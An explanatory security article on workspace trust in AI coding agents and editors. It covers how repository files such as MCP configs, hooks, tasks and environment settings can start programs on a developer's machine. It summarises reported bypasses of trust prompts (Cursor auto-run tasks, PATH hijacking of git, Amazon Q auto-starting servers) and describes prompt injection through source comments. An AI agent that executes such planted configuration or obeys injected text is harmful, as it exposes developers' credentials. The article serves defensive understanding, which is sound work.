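# Workspace trust and repository-supplied tool configurations in coding agents

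## Project files that can start programs on a developer's machine

Workspace trust is a safeguard in code editors and AI coding tools. When a developer first opens a project folder, the program prompts them to confirm that they trust it, and keeps part of the folder's configuration disabled until they do. The safeguard is needed because a project can contain, alongside its source code, files that specify programs for the developer's tools to start. AI coding tools read many such files, and since 2025 security researchers have repeatedly reported cases in which a project's programs ran before the prompt appeared, without any prompt, or long after the developer had approved the folder once.

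A repository is a project folder and the history of its changes, which a version-control program (nearly always Git) records. Each developer usually clones the repository, which means downloading it with its history from a server such as GitHub, then saves changes as commits and pulls in colleagues' commits. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads and edits a project and runs commands on the user's machine. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google work in a terminal, while the editors Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and Cursor include their own agents. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a report from the AI security company Mindgard, describes these agents as applications that run shell commands, edit files and start other processes with the user's permissions.

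To query a database or control a browser, an agent usually needs a server that gives it tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A remote MCP server is a service that a developer adds by writing down its web address. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that a local MCP server is a process that the agent starts on the developer's machine and communicates with through standard input and output (stdio), the plain text channels that every program has. Adding a local server therefore means writing down the command that starts it.

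Teams commit such configuration to the repository, as they do build scripts, so that a new colleague who clones the project has the same tools as everyone else with no setup. Anthropic recommends committing MCP server configurations and the settings file that holds a team's permissions and automatic commands. The difficulty is that any contributor with commit access can change these project settings, as Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed out in *Caught in the Hook* (2026), a study of Claude Code from the security company Check Point.

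### What each kind of file can do

The most direct thing a project file can do is start a process. An MCP entry for a local server has a `command` field that names a program and usually an `args` field that lists its arguments. Claude Code reads these entries from `.mcp.json`, Codex from `.codex/config.toml`, Gemini CLI from `.gemini/settings.json` and Cursor from `.cursor/mcp.json`. In Codex, an entry can also set the working directory, supply environment values, and name variables for Codex to pass to the new process. An entry for a remote server needs only an address, but in Claude Code it can also start a process through a `headersHelper` field, which names a command that produces the request headers when Claude Code connects. A remote entry can also send information off the developer's machine, because its address and headers may refer to variables there. Claude Code partly prevents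 this by treating well-known credential variables, including its own API key, as empty in those two fields.

A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic defines hook events for the start and end of a session, for each user message, and for the points before and after every tool call. Hooks are typically used for simple jobs, such as running a code formatter after each edit or blocking a deletion. Anthropic also suggests a hook that prints the last five commits for the model to use. But a command hook inherits Claude Code's environment variables, including any passwords or keys the developer keeps there. Tasks are an older equivalent in editors, and VS Code can run them when a folder opens. Development containers have set-up commands that run when the container is created or started. Datadog Security Labs also includes skills, which are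 packages of instructions for the model, because a skill in Claude Code could run commands before the model saw its text.

Other settings only change what programs do when they start later. Claude Code's project settings can define environment variables for the session and for every process that the session starts. One of these is `PATH`, the list of folders that the system searches, in order, when a program runs another program by name. Datadog Security Labs put a folder from the repository at the front of the list, so when Claude Code ran Git during startup to get information about the project, it ran the repository's own script named `git` instead. Variables such as `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` have a similar effect on Node.js and Python programs. Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of forbidden names will always have gaps, because any program may use some variable in this way.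 Donenfeld and Vanunu examined `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests, along with the user's API key.

Allow lists expand what the agent may do without asking. A rule in the project's `.claude/settings.json` can permit every command that begins with `npm run test`, for example, and another entry can give the agent access to more directories. The `npm run test` rule is broader than it looks because the project's `package.json` defines what that command does, so the same contributor can write both the permission and the command. Anthropic treats allow rules and extra directories as grants of capability that take effect only after the user trusts the workspace. Rules that deny an action or require the agent to ask first apply immediately.

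Instruction files are plain text that the agent reads as guidance. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, Codex uses `AGENTS.md`, and Gemini CLI uses `GEMINI.md`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads its file at the start of every session. Instruction files have the least direct control over the machine because text alone can't start a process. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that instructions shape what the model attempts, but the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. However, if a repository also contains an allow list, an instruction file can prompt the model to run a command that the allow list lets it run without asking the user first.

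For Claude Code, Codex and VS Code the vendors' current documentation confirms most of the files below. Mindgard describes those of Gemini CLI.

| Product | File in the repository | What it can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | `.mcp.json` | Start local MCP servers, connect to remote ones, run a command that supplies their headers |
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json` | Run hooks, set environment variables, allow or deny actions, open further directories, add sources of plugins |
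| Claude Code | `.claude/skills/` | Give the model instructions, some with commands inside |
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, or `AGENTS.md` in its place | Steer the model |
| Codex | `.codex/config.toml` | Start local MCP servers, connect to remote ones, run hooks, change many other settings |
| Codex | `hooks.json` in `.codex/` | Run hooks |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` | Steer the model |
| VS Code | `.vscode/mcp.json` and `.mcp.json` | Start local MCP servers, connect to remote ones |
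| VS Code | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Run tasks, including when the folder opens |
| VS Code | `.vscode/settings.json` | Change editor settings, some of which can lead to running project code |
| VS Code | `.devcontainer/` | Run commands when a development container is set up or starts |
| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | Start local MCP servers |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md` | Steer the model |
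| Cursor | `.cursor/mcp.json` | Start local MCP servers |

More than one product can read the same file. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists the `.mcp.json` at the root of a project as one of the files VS Code gets its MCP servers from, and Claude Code reads that file too. Claude Code can also use an `AGENTS.md` that a team wrote for other agents. Plugins add an indirect route, because a Claude Code plugin can bundle its own MCP servers, which start automatically once the user enables the plugin.

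### From a configuration entry to a running process

A harmless case shows how little has to happen. Suppose a repository contains this `.mcp.json`:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "project-notes": {
      "command": "python3",
      "args": ["tools/notes_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The repository also contains the script `tools/notes_server.py`, which provides the agent with one tool that returns the text of the project's notes. When the script runs, it first writes the current time to a file called `started.txt`. A developer who has never seen the project now opens it in Claude Code.

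1. She clones the repository, moves into the folder and types `claude`. She has not asked the model anything yet.
2. Claude Code finds no record that she trusts this folder, so it shows the trust prompt, the question that an editor or agent asks, usually once per folder, before it lets the project's configuration take effect. She accepts.
3. Claude Code reads `.mcp.json`, as it does at the start of each session. The entry has no `type` field, so Claude Code treats it as a local stdio server.
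4. The server `project-notes` is new to this machine. Claude Code therefore asks for a per-server approval, a separate question about this one server, and she accepts again.
5. Claude Code starts `python3` with the script as its argument. Python executes the script from the top, and `started.txt` appears in the folder.
6. The server reports which tools it has. If the developer later asks about the notes, the model may choose to call the tool, and Claude Code may ask her to permit the call. When she ends the session, Claude Code signals the process to stop.

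The model is not involved in any step up to the appearance of `started.txt`, so its judgement about suspicious code makes no difference. The rules that govern the model's shell commands do not apply either, because no one has issued a shell command through the agent. Claude Code's optional sandbox would not change this, because Anthropic describes it as covering shell commands and their child processes, and the server is neither.

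A program started by a project file runs under the developer's account, so it can read whatever she can read and send it anywhere her network allows. Mindgard notes that this access tends to include SSH keys (the files that log her in to other computers), cloud credentials and the right to push code towards production systems.

In Codex, a project can configure an MCP server with three lines in `.codex/config.toml`. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex started such a server as soon as a trusted project opened, without a response from the model or approval of the command. Codex asks for a separate review of hooks, but that review did not cover MCP servers.

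The entry also gives little information about what will run. It names a script, which a later commit can change without touching `.mcp.json`. It may also name code outside the repository. For example, the browser server that Anthropic uses to teach the feature is launched with `npx -y @playwright/mcp@latest`, which downloads a package from the public npm registry and installs it without asking for confirmation. The package's code isn't visible in the entry, only its name.

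### Settings scopes and precedence

Since a developer, a team and an employer may all configure the same agent, each product needs a rule for conflicts. The rule depends on the settings scope, the place a setting comes from. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives five levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its machines;
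2. settings that the user passes on the command line for one session;
3. `.claude/settings.local.json`, the user's personal file for one project;
4. `.claude/settings.json`, the project's shared file;
5. `~/.claude/settings.json`, the user's personal file for all projects.

The project's shared settings file overrides the preferences a user has set for all projects. This makes sense for a team, because a shared convention would be of little use if each member's general preferences overrode it. But when someone opens a stranger's repository, the stranger's settings take precedence by default. In an example from Anthropic, a user turns off all hooks in her personal settings, but a repository's settings can turn them back on. If she turns them off on the command line instead, the repository's settings can't turn them back on.

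Claude Code combines lists from all scopes, so a repository can add allow rules to the user's own. It cannot remove a user's deny rule, and a deny rule from any scope overrides an allow rule. Claude Code combines hooks in the same way. When MCP servers share a name, it uses the whole entry from the highest-priority source. Servers that the user has added privately for one project come first, then those in the project's `.mcp.json`, then those that the user has configured for all projects. A repository can therefore replace one of the user's general servers inside that project by defining a server with the same name, subject to approval.

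Anthropic no longer lets a project set certain keys. Since version 2.1.257, for example, a repository cannot put Claude Code into the mode that skips permission prompts. Other keys, including allow rules and most environment variables, take effect only after the user trusts the workspace.

Codex has a similar order of precedence. OpenAI's *Config basics* puts command-line options first, followed by a profile (a named set of values that the user selects), the project's files, the user's file, a system-wide file and the built-in defaults. Administrators can impose additional limits. Here too, the project's files override the user's file if the user has trusted the project. If not, Codex skips the project's `.codex/` folders entirely.

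Codex also reads configuration from more folders than Claude Code, which takes its shared settings file only from the folder in which the session runs. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads every `.codex/config.toml` from the project root down to the current folder, and the file closest to the current folder takes precedence. A reviewer who checks only the top of a repository could miss a Codex file several levels down, which takes effect for anyone who starts Codex in that subfolder.

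Mindgard's and OpenAI's accounts of what a Codex project file can change differ slightly. Mindgard, which reported its findings to OpenAI in February 2026, listed settings that a project could change, including the model provider, notification command, sandbox level and approval policy. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* now lists provider, authentication, notification and telemetry-routing keys as excluded from project files, and Codex ignores any API address set there. These exclusions do not cover the sandbox level or approval policy, so Mindgard's list may still be correct about those two settings.

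### The threat model and three deliveries

The attacker in these cases controls some of a repository's content but has no password and no account on the victim's machine, and cannot edit the settings in the victim's home directory or her employer's settings. The victim opens the folder in an editor or an agent and answers any questions that appear. She does not have to build the project, run its tests or install its dependencies.

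Configuration files that can start programs add the most danger when people open a repository without thinking of it as running anything, such as to review a change, judge a library's quality, or ask an agent what the code does. They add little danger for a developer who means to run the project, as those who download one usually do, because its build scripts can do anything that a malicious MCP entry can. Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that developers tend to regard configuration files as metadata and rarely examine them as closely as code. Datadog Security Labs advises treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script. This advice is sound, and it implies that these tools have mostly removed the difference between opening a project and executing it.

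Attackers can deliver the files in three ways, and the route affects both what they control and what the victim sees.

In the simplest case, the victim makes a fresh clone of the attacker's repository. The attacker publishes a useful-looking tool, tutorial or code sample, or poses as a recruiter and sends the link as a take-home exercise. Cloning downloads the project's files and history, but Git creates a new `.git` directory on the victim's machine for its own records and configuration. The attacker's Git configuration and Git hook scripts (which are separate from a coding agent's hooks) are therefore not copied. The attacker does control everything in the working folder, including the agent's configuration files. The victim normally sees a trust prompt, because the folder is new to her machine.

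If someone compresses a whole project folder and sends it, the archive includes the `.git` directory. The sender has chosen that directory's contents, including the Git configuration, which can also name programs to run. The file `.claude/settings.local.json` is meant to be the user's own, so Claude Code holds back its allow rules if Git tracks the file, since it then came with the repository. In an unpacked archive, however, the file may be untracked and still come from the sender. Anthropic limits the exposure by letting Claude Code check whether Git tracks the file only after the user has trusted the folder or a parent folder whose trust extends to it. Sessions that a script starts, where no trust prompt can appear, count as trusted for this purpose.

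The remaining route is a change to a repository that the victim already uses. The attacker can introduce it through a pull request (a proposed change) that a maintainer accepts, a stolen GitHub token, a colleague's compromised laptop, or legitimate write access. Mindgard doubts that review will reliably stop such a change, because it can be one altered word in an `.mcp.json` among forty changed files, and the reviewer may not know that the field starts a process. A reviewer who checks out the proposed branch to try it has the altered configuration on her disk before anyone has merged it. The attacker doesn't need to lure the victim to an unfamiliar project, because she receives the change when she pulls the latest commits and then starts her agent in a folder she already trusts.

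## What a workspace trust prompt asks and what it holds back

The trust prompt is older than most coding agents. Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in VS Code 1.57, and its release notes, *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021), link the feature to CVE-2021-34529, a publicly catalogued software vulnerability. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code keeps it in Restricted Mode and switches off features that could run the project's code.

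### Why VS Code asks about the authors

Microsoft had previously dealt with each danger separately. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), an article on the VS Code blog, gives two examples. The extension for Jupyter notebooks warned users that JavaScript inside a notebook could run when they opened its visualisers. ESLint, a program that checks code for mistakes and style (a linter), needed a warning that blocked the whole editor, because the risk arose as soon as the folder loaded. A project can supply its own copy of a linter, and the editor may load that copy instead of the one the user installed.

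Dias came to believe that this approach could not keep up. Users had to answer several slightly different questions, and no answer applied to the whole project. Microsoft had to add another warning whenever someone found another way to run code. A single question in the editor gave all extensions one answer to rely on, and extension developers no longer had to write their own warnings.

Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Update Improves Workspace Trust, Jupyter Functionality* (2021) reported that the prompt asked users whether they trusted the people who wrote the files in the folder. Dias explains that it asks about authors because VS Code can't determine whether code is malicious, where it came from or whether the user means to contribute to it. The user usually knows whether the code came from an employer, a friend or a stranger.

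Asking about authorship makes reasonable use of what the user knows, but authorship is only a rough guide to what a folder contains. A large project may have hundreds of contributors, and a user who trusts it normally knows the name of an organisation, not the people who can commit. Microsoft also goes by organisation in its guidance, which describes repositories from well-known GitHub organisations, including its own, as usually safe to trust. The question works best for a fresh clone from a stranger and works badly when an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, because the user can then answer yes in good faith and still be wrong about the files.

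Microsoft has changed when Visual Studio Code prompts users to trust a folder. Early designs opened new folders in Restricted Mode, marked them with small icons, and requested trust only when a feature needed it. According to Dias, people ignored the notifications, and few granted trust through them. In user studies, participants thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. Microsoft therefore released a dialog that appeared as soon as a folder opened. Five years later, release 1.126 (2026) went back to opening new folders in Restricted Mode, now with a banner across the top of the window. Microsoft said the dialog had interrupted users before they could look at the folder's contents.

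The newer default is safer for users who do nothing, and it lets them read the files before they decide. It is less clear whether it avoids the confusion of 2021, because the release notes include no usage data. Dias chose this behaviour for himself in 2021, but he already knew what Restricted Mode was.

### What Restricted Mode switches off

The 2021 release restricted tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions. The current list in Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the feature's user guide, adds terminals and AI agents:

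- VS Code does not run the project's tasks, or even list them, until the user trusts the folder.
- It does not start a debugging session, because debug extensions can launch programs when a session begins.
- It ignores a set of workspace settings, such as those that give the path of a program to run. Other workspace settings still apply.
- It disables or limits extensions that have not declared full support for Restricted Mode.
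- It does not open a terminal by default, because a shell can run code from the current folder when it starts. A user who has configured her shell to prevent this can allow terminals.
- It does not run agents, either in the editor or in the separate Agents window, which shares the same trust decision.

In VS Code's Restricted Mode, the user can still browse and edit the source code, though some language features may stop working. If she tries to run a task, start the debugger or open a terminal, VS Code asks whether she trusts the folder. If she cancels, the folder stays in Restricted Mode.

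Extensions need their own rule because Microsoft does not write most of them and cannot know which parts of each one are dangerous. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* tells authors to declare one of three values in the extension's manifest, the file that describes it to the editor. With `true`, the extension works as usual. With `false`, it stays off until the user grants trust. With `limited`, it runs with its risky features off. VS Code's built-in PHP extension, for example, has a setting for the path of the PHP program. An extension could protect such a setting with this declaration:

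```json
"capabilities": {
  "untrustedWorkspaces": {
    "supported": "limited",
    "description": "The path of the PHP program needs trust.",
    "restrictedConfigurations": ["php.validate.executablePath"]
  }
}
```

In Restricted Mode, VS Code then gives the extension the user's value for that setting instead of the project's. If an author declares nothing, VS Code disables the extension as unsupported, unless it contains no code, as with a colour theme. Users can override the declaration for individual extensions.

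This arrangement depends on authors judging their own extensions correctly. The guide suggests that they ask whether the extension treats anything in the folder as code, or takes settings from the folder that affect what it executes. If an author carelessly declares `true`, VS Code won't correct the mistake. Restricted Mode also can't stop a malicious extension, which can ignore it. Dias describes Workspace Trust as helping good extensions make good decisions. To deal with bad ones, VS Code has a separate prompt about the extension's publisher.

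A window with no folder open also gets full trust by default, without a prompt, as do GitHub Codespaces (development machines that GitHub hosts) and running Docker containers that the user attaches to. Microsoft reasons that these are managed environments that the user should already trust highly.

Some tools still show their own warnings despite the central question, because they work with many editors and can't assume that each one has asked it. One example is SourceKit-LSP, a language server (a background program that supplies an editor with code analysis) for the Swift language. In *Is SourceKit-LSP of Swift 6.4 asking for workspace trust?*, a discussion on the Swift forums, a developer of the server explains that it shows its own trust dialog if the project's top folder contains either of two configuration directories. An editor that already has a trust mechanism can tell the server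 to skip the dialog, but a project's configuration file can't, because an untrusted project could then turn off the warning about itself.

### How trust passes to subfolders

When a user trusts a folder in VS Code, she also trusts every folder inside it. She can also trust a parent folder, such as the one that holds all her projects. Dias presents this as a way to make up for the intrusive dialog of 2021, because interviews had shown that developers generally keep their source code in one main folder and consider it trustworthy. He keeps his organisation's code in a trusted folder and everything else in a separate one, where he decides project by project. The current guide recommends a similar split.

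Whether VS Code trusts a repository can depend on where it is on the disk. If a developer has trusted her main projects folder and clones a stranger's repository into it, VS Code opens the clone with full trust and doesn't show a prompt. This is path-bound trust, meaning trust recorded for a folder's location, whatever the folder later contains. It suits people who sort their clones carefully, but a repository cloned into a trusted folder by mistake opens without the protection.

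Until release 1.126, Visual Studio Code's page for managing trust had a "Trust Parent" button beside the "Trust" button. According to the release notes, the two looked alike, so users could trust more folders than they meant to. Microsoft removed the "Trust Parent" button, and a user who wants to trust a parent folder must now add its path to a list. VS Code is stricter with windows that hold several folders. If the user adds a folder and declines to trust it, the whole window switches to Restricted Mode.

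### When a project's MCP server gets its own question

Microsoft describes four trust boundaries in VS Code: the workspace, the extension publisher, the MCP server and the network destination. It explains on the same page that one decision can cover related boundaries, such as a workspace and its MCP configuration.

Whether an MCP server needs its own trust decision depends on where its configuration comes from. Servers configured in the project's `.vscode/mcp.json` or in the `.mcp.json` at its root inherit the trust that the user gave the workspace. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that these servers can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project, and advises users to check the commands for tasks, hooks and MCP servers before trusting it. Servers from other sources, such as the user's own profile, can require a separate decision, and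 VS Code may ask again after their configuration changes. Visual Studio Code's *MCP configuration reference* makes the same distinction, noting that the command for resetting MCP trust affects only servers from outside the workspace.

Visual Studio Code's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* gives a different rule. A user who adds a server to a workspace, or changes its configuration, must confirm that she trusts the server before it starts for the first time. This page is probably older, since it does not mention the `.mcp.json` file at the project's root, which the other three pages cover. A developer who learned the older rule could trust a folder while expecting a separate prompt about its server, which no longer appears.

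It is odd that, under the current rule, an MCP server that the user configured in her own profile can trigger a separate trust prompt, while one that a stranger configured in a repository gets only the workspace prompt. One argument for this rule is that Workspace Trust already lets the project's tasks run, so a hostile author whose folder is trusted does not need an MCP server, and a second prompt would mostly add another click. However, the user may have trusted the folder to use a terminal or debugger, without ever learning that the project had an MCP server.

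A one-click install button on a web page can also add a server to the user's configuration. den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* explains that older versions of VS Code added the server without first showing the user what she was adding, and supports a prompt before installation. That prompt applies when a user installs a server and does not affect servers that arrive in a repository.

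Unlike VS Code, Claude Code asks users to approve each project server separately, though Anthropic notes that some sessions skip this step. A user who had to answer two prompts for the `project-notes` server in Claude Code would therefore answer only one in VS Code.

### How other products draw the line

The editor Zed added its prompt in December 2025. Swanson (2025), in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, attributes the change to two vulnerability reports from Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard, which showed that project settings could start MCP servers and language servers before the user could review them. Theia, an open-source development environment, follows the VS Code model and uses the same question about authors in its dialog. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a comparable feature for a terminal agent and lists it as disabled by default. IBM's *Workspace trust* does the same for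 Bob, IBM's coding agent.

| Product | Held back before a yes | Usable after a refusal | How long a yes lasts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| VS Code | Tasks, debugging, terminals, agents, some settings, many extensions | Browsing and editing | Until the user removes the folder from a list |
| Zed | Project settings, tasks, debug configurations, automatic task hooks, language servers, the project's MCP servers | Editing, and tools that Zed installs globally | Across restarts, separately for each remote connection |
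| Theia | Tasks, debugging, all AI features, automatic start of MCP servers, extensions that declare `false` | Browsing, search, syntax highlighting | Future sessions, until the user revokes it |
| Claude Code | Allow rules, most environment variables; `.mcp.json` servers also need their own approval | Anthropic's security page describes no restricted session | Saved for the directory; in the home directory, one session only |
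| Codex | The project's `.codex/` configuration, hooks and rules | The agent, with the user's own configuration | Saved for the project's path |
| Gemini CLI | Project settings, `.env` files, all MCP servers, custom commands | The agent, which asks before every tool | Saved for the folder |
| IBM Bob | Project settings, MCP servers, skills, custom modes and subagents, instruction files | The agent, which asks before every tool | Saved for the folder |

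JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA, also ask whether to trust unfamiliar projects and offer a safe mode for browsing them. Cursor's editor inherits Workspace Trust from VS Code but has shipped with it off by default, so many of its users will never have seen the prompt.

The products differ most in whether the agent runs in an untrusted folder. VS Code and Theia turn it off, while Codex, Gemini CLI and Bob keep it running without the project's configuration. Keeping it running makes sense for a terminal program, which has no other use when its agent is off, whereas an editor can still show files.

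They also differ in which of the user's own tools they allow in a stranger's folder. Zed starts globally installed language servers and MCP servers as usual, but blocks automatic task hooks even when the user defined them for all projects. OpenAI lets the user's own hooks run in an untrusted project. Gemini CLI is the strictest and turns off every MCP server and the user's own custom commands. Dias's point about linters partly justifies the stricter choices, because a hook that the user wrote to run a linter could still load the project's copy. But users also have a reason to leave a safe mode that disables their familiar tools.

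In an untrusted workspace, VS Code by default disables extensions that don't declare whether they support such workspaces, while Theia IDE loads them. Theia also treats a declaration of `limited` support as `true`, so an extension that VS Code would restrict can run without restriction in Theia. Theia's documentation acknowledges both behaviors. Theia is thorough about AI features, however. It does not load the project's prompt templates, and it ignores project preferences that would loosen tool-call confirmation.

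None of these vendors documents an expiry date for trust once a user grants it. Codex saves the answer in the user's configuration file, and *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding (#4941)*, a change to its source code, shows that the file marks each project path as either "trusted" or "untrusted". Zed also saves a refusal and stops opening the dialog for that folder. When Gemini CLI is connected to an editor, the editor's trust decision takes priority over Gemini CLI's own record, so a developer who trusted a folder in the editor to use the debugger has also trusted it for the agent.

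### Three things that "trust" can mean

Much of the difficulty comes from the word itself, which covers three separate judgements in these products.

The VS Code dialog asks whether the user trusts the code's authors, but answering yes grants permission to run the code. Trust and permission often go together, but not always. A developer may trust a colleague completely and still not want to run his half-finished branch on a laptop that holds production credentials. A malware analyst may want to use a disposable virtual machine to run code from someone she distrusts, but to get the features she needs, she has to click a button stating that she trusts the authors. Swanson mentions users with sandboxed machines as a reason for Zed's setting that trusts every folder automatically, which doesn't require them to vouch for anyone.

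Theia's dialog has a note under the question that code in the folder may run if the user answers yes, which partly clarifies what the user is permitting. Zed's dialog doesn't mention authors and instead has an option to trust the project and continue. This wording is closer to what the user is permitting, but she still needs to know what the project would start.

Permission for one tool is narrower than workspace trust. It can mean allowing one MCP server to start, or allowing the agent to make one call to it. VS Code's documentation treats these as separate steps, and treats authentication, which gives a server access to an outside service, as a third. A user might reasonably let a project run its tests but refuse to start its database server, or start the server but still want to see each query before it runs.

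This kind of permission can still cover less than it appears to. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* points out that in Codex's separate review of hooks, the user checks the hook's exact definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. In VS Code, a server's configuration can request a sandbox that limits the server's access to files and the network, and VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically. A project can include that request in `.vscode/mcp.json`, so it can remove the prompts for individual calls by accepting limits it has largely written itself.

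A server written by a trustworthy author can still fetch a malicious web page. Anthropic warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose the user to prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions meant to redirect it.

### A reviewer who wants an agent to read but not run

A developer receives a link to an unfamiliar library and wants an agent to summarise the code and look for anything suspicious before she decides whether to use it. She doesn't trust the author, doesn't want any of the project's code to run, and needs only the file-reading tool. A single yes-or-no question about the folder doesn't fit this request well.

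In VS Code, a developer who wants the agent's help in deciding whether to trust a folder must trust the folder first. Restricted Mode lets her read the code herself but disables the agent. Trusting the folder restores the agent but also permits the project's tasks and allows its MCP servers to start. Microsoft has good reason to be cautious, since an agent can read any file in the project into its context, and a stranger's file may contain a prompt injection.

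Claude Code gives the user finer control after the trust prompt. The user can refuse the project's MCP servers and can choose Manual mode, in which the agent starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Interactive sessions now start by default in a different mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Even if the user takes both measures, trusting the folder puts the project's allow rules and environment variables into effect and allows its hooks to run.

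Codex comes closer, because if she marks the project as untrusted, the agent still works but skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules. OpenAI's list of what it skips does not include `AGENTS.md`, which is outside the `.codex/` folder, so the author may still be able to give the model instructions through that file. Zed may suit her too, because its list of restricted features does not include the agent.

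As documented, Bob's safe mode fits the case best. IBM states that the agent ignores the project's settings, MCP servers, skills and instruction files, and asks before it uses any tool. IBM also recommends starting an unfamiliar project in this mode to understand it before granting trust, which is what the reviewer wants to do.

Even there, the separation between reading and running is incomplete. The agent can skip `AGENTS.md` and still find the same instructions in a source comment, because it has to read the source to do its job. If a comment persuades the model to propose a command, only the reviewer can stop it, by refusing at the next prompt. Microsoft notes that people pay less attention to such prompts as they approve more of them. An agent that cannot run commands would serve the reviewer better, because a mistaken click could not execute anything.

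## Programs started with no question asked

A trust prompt protects a developer only if it appears and covers the program that is about to start. Cursor ships with its prompt off, Amazon's coding assistant started servers without asking about them, and a flaw in Codex could make it treat a repository's configuration as the user's own. Build servers are a harder case because no one is there to answer a prompt when an agent runs.

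### An editor with its prompt off

Cursor inherits tasks from VS Code along with Workspace Trust. An option in `.vscode/tasks.json` makes a task run whenever the folder opens, as in this harmless example, which writes the date to a file:

```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [
    {
      "label": "note the date",
      "type": "shell",
      "command": "date > opened.txt",
      "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
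    }
  ]
}
```

If a stranger's repository contains this file, VS Code does not run the task until the developer trusts the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* reported in September 2025 that Cursor, in its default configuration, runs it immediately. The developer sees no dialog, and the task runs even if she never uses the agent. The task has her permissions, so a hostile one could copy her cloud keys and access tokens. Attackers have used editor tasks in real campaigns.

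Before Oasis Security complained, Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* had described the same default using a different file. If a project's `.vscode/settings.json` set the path of the PHP program, Cursor ran whatever was at that path as soon as the developer viewed a PHP file. Restricted Mode would have ignored the project's path. Imperva also found a November 2023 GitHub issue about the default, in which a maintainer had replied that Workspace Trust was off and that users could turn it on. Cursor gave Oasis Security much the same answer two years later and promised new security guidance.

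The guidance did not change Cursor's default, which leaves Workspace Trust off. In its October 2025 documentation, Cursor explained that Restricted Mode breaks AI and other features that people use the editor for, and recommended a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Cursor's *Agent Security* still listed the same default in September 2026, with a shorter version of the same reason.

The reason is accurate but incomplete. VS Code's Restricted Mode switches agents off, and a prompt that disables the product's main feature after a refusal would teach most users to accept. But Cursor's advice requires developers to make the same judgement the prompt would require, without a reminder, and then to open a different program. A prompt also need not disable the agent after a refusal. Zed starts every new project in its own restricted mode and does not list the agent among the features this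 mode disables. Cursor could also turn off only automatic tasks by setting `task.allowAutomaticTasks` to `off`, which is one of the steps Oasis Security recommends to users. That would leave the AI features working, though it would not have stopped Imperva's PHP example.

The default is also inconsistent with the rest of Cursor's design. Cursor requires approval for MCP connections and, by default, for terminal commands that the agent proposes. An attacker who can commit files to the repository can therefore avoid the approval prompt by putting a command in `.vscode/tasks.json` instead of `.cursor/mcp.json`.

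In 2026 Cursor restated its position in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, which offers Workspace Trust as a control for customers who include malicious repositories in their threat model. The post dealt with another way to run code without a prompt. When Cursor looked for Git on Windows, it could run a `git.exe` planted at the top of the open folder. Cursor fixed this in version 3.13.25, which works out Git's full path itself and rejects any copy inside the folder. Cursor treated the Git lookup as a bug but kept automatic tasks as a feature. Tasks are documented behaviour and the lookup was a mistake, but both expose a developer who opens a malicious folder to the same harm.

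Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* advises company administrators to enforce Workspace Trust through device management software. An individual has to know that the setting `security.workspace.trust.enabled` exists. Freelancers and students who open a stranger's take-home exercise rarely have an administrator to set it for them.

### A plugin that started servers from the open folder

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as a plugin for VS Code, JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Visual Studio. In April 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found that the VS Code plugin read `.amazonq/mcp.json` from the open project and started every local MCP server defined there. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, the plugin did this when the developer opened the folder and activated Amazon Q, without showing a dialog that named the servers. The flaw is CVE-2026-12957.

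The new processes inherited the developer's whole environment. For someone who works with cloud services, that usually includes AWS keys, tokens for other cloud tools and access to the program that holds their SSH keys. To demonstrate the danger, Wiz defined a server whose command looked up the developer's AWS identity and sent it to an outside address. The identity does not include the account's keys, so the test proved only that a project's process could act as the developer. The process could have read the keys from the same environment without any extra access. Wiz recommends that tools give a new process only the variables it needs, which would have reduced the damage here even without an approval prompt.

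Wiz and Amazon give different accounts of whether the user was prompted. Wiz writes that Amazon Q showed no prompt and did not check workspace trust. AWS's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), states that the attack requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted. The Hacker News (2026) reported both versions without settling which was right. Both may be true if Amazon Q had not declared support for Restricted Mode. VS Code would then have kept the plugin off until the user trusted the folder, and the plugin would never have made its own check. A developer who had already trusted the parent folder would have seen no prompt.

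In its CVE record, Amazon repeats the condition that the developer must trust the workspace. This requirement makes the flaw narrower than Wiz's account suggests, because a developer who refused the prompt was safe. However, developers who accepted could not learn from the prompt that servers would start.

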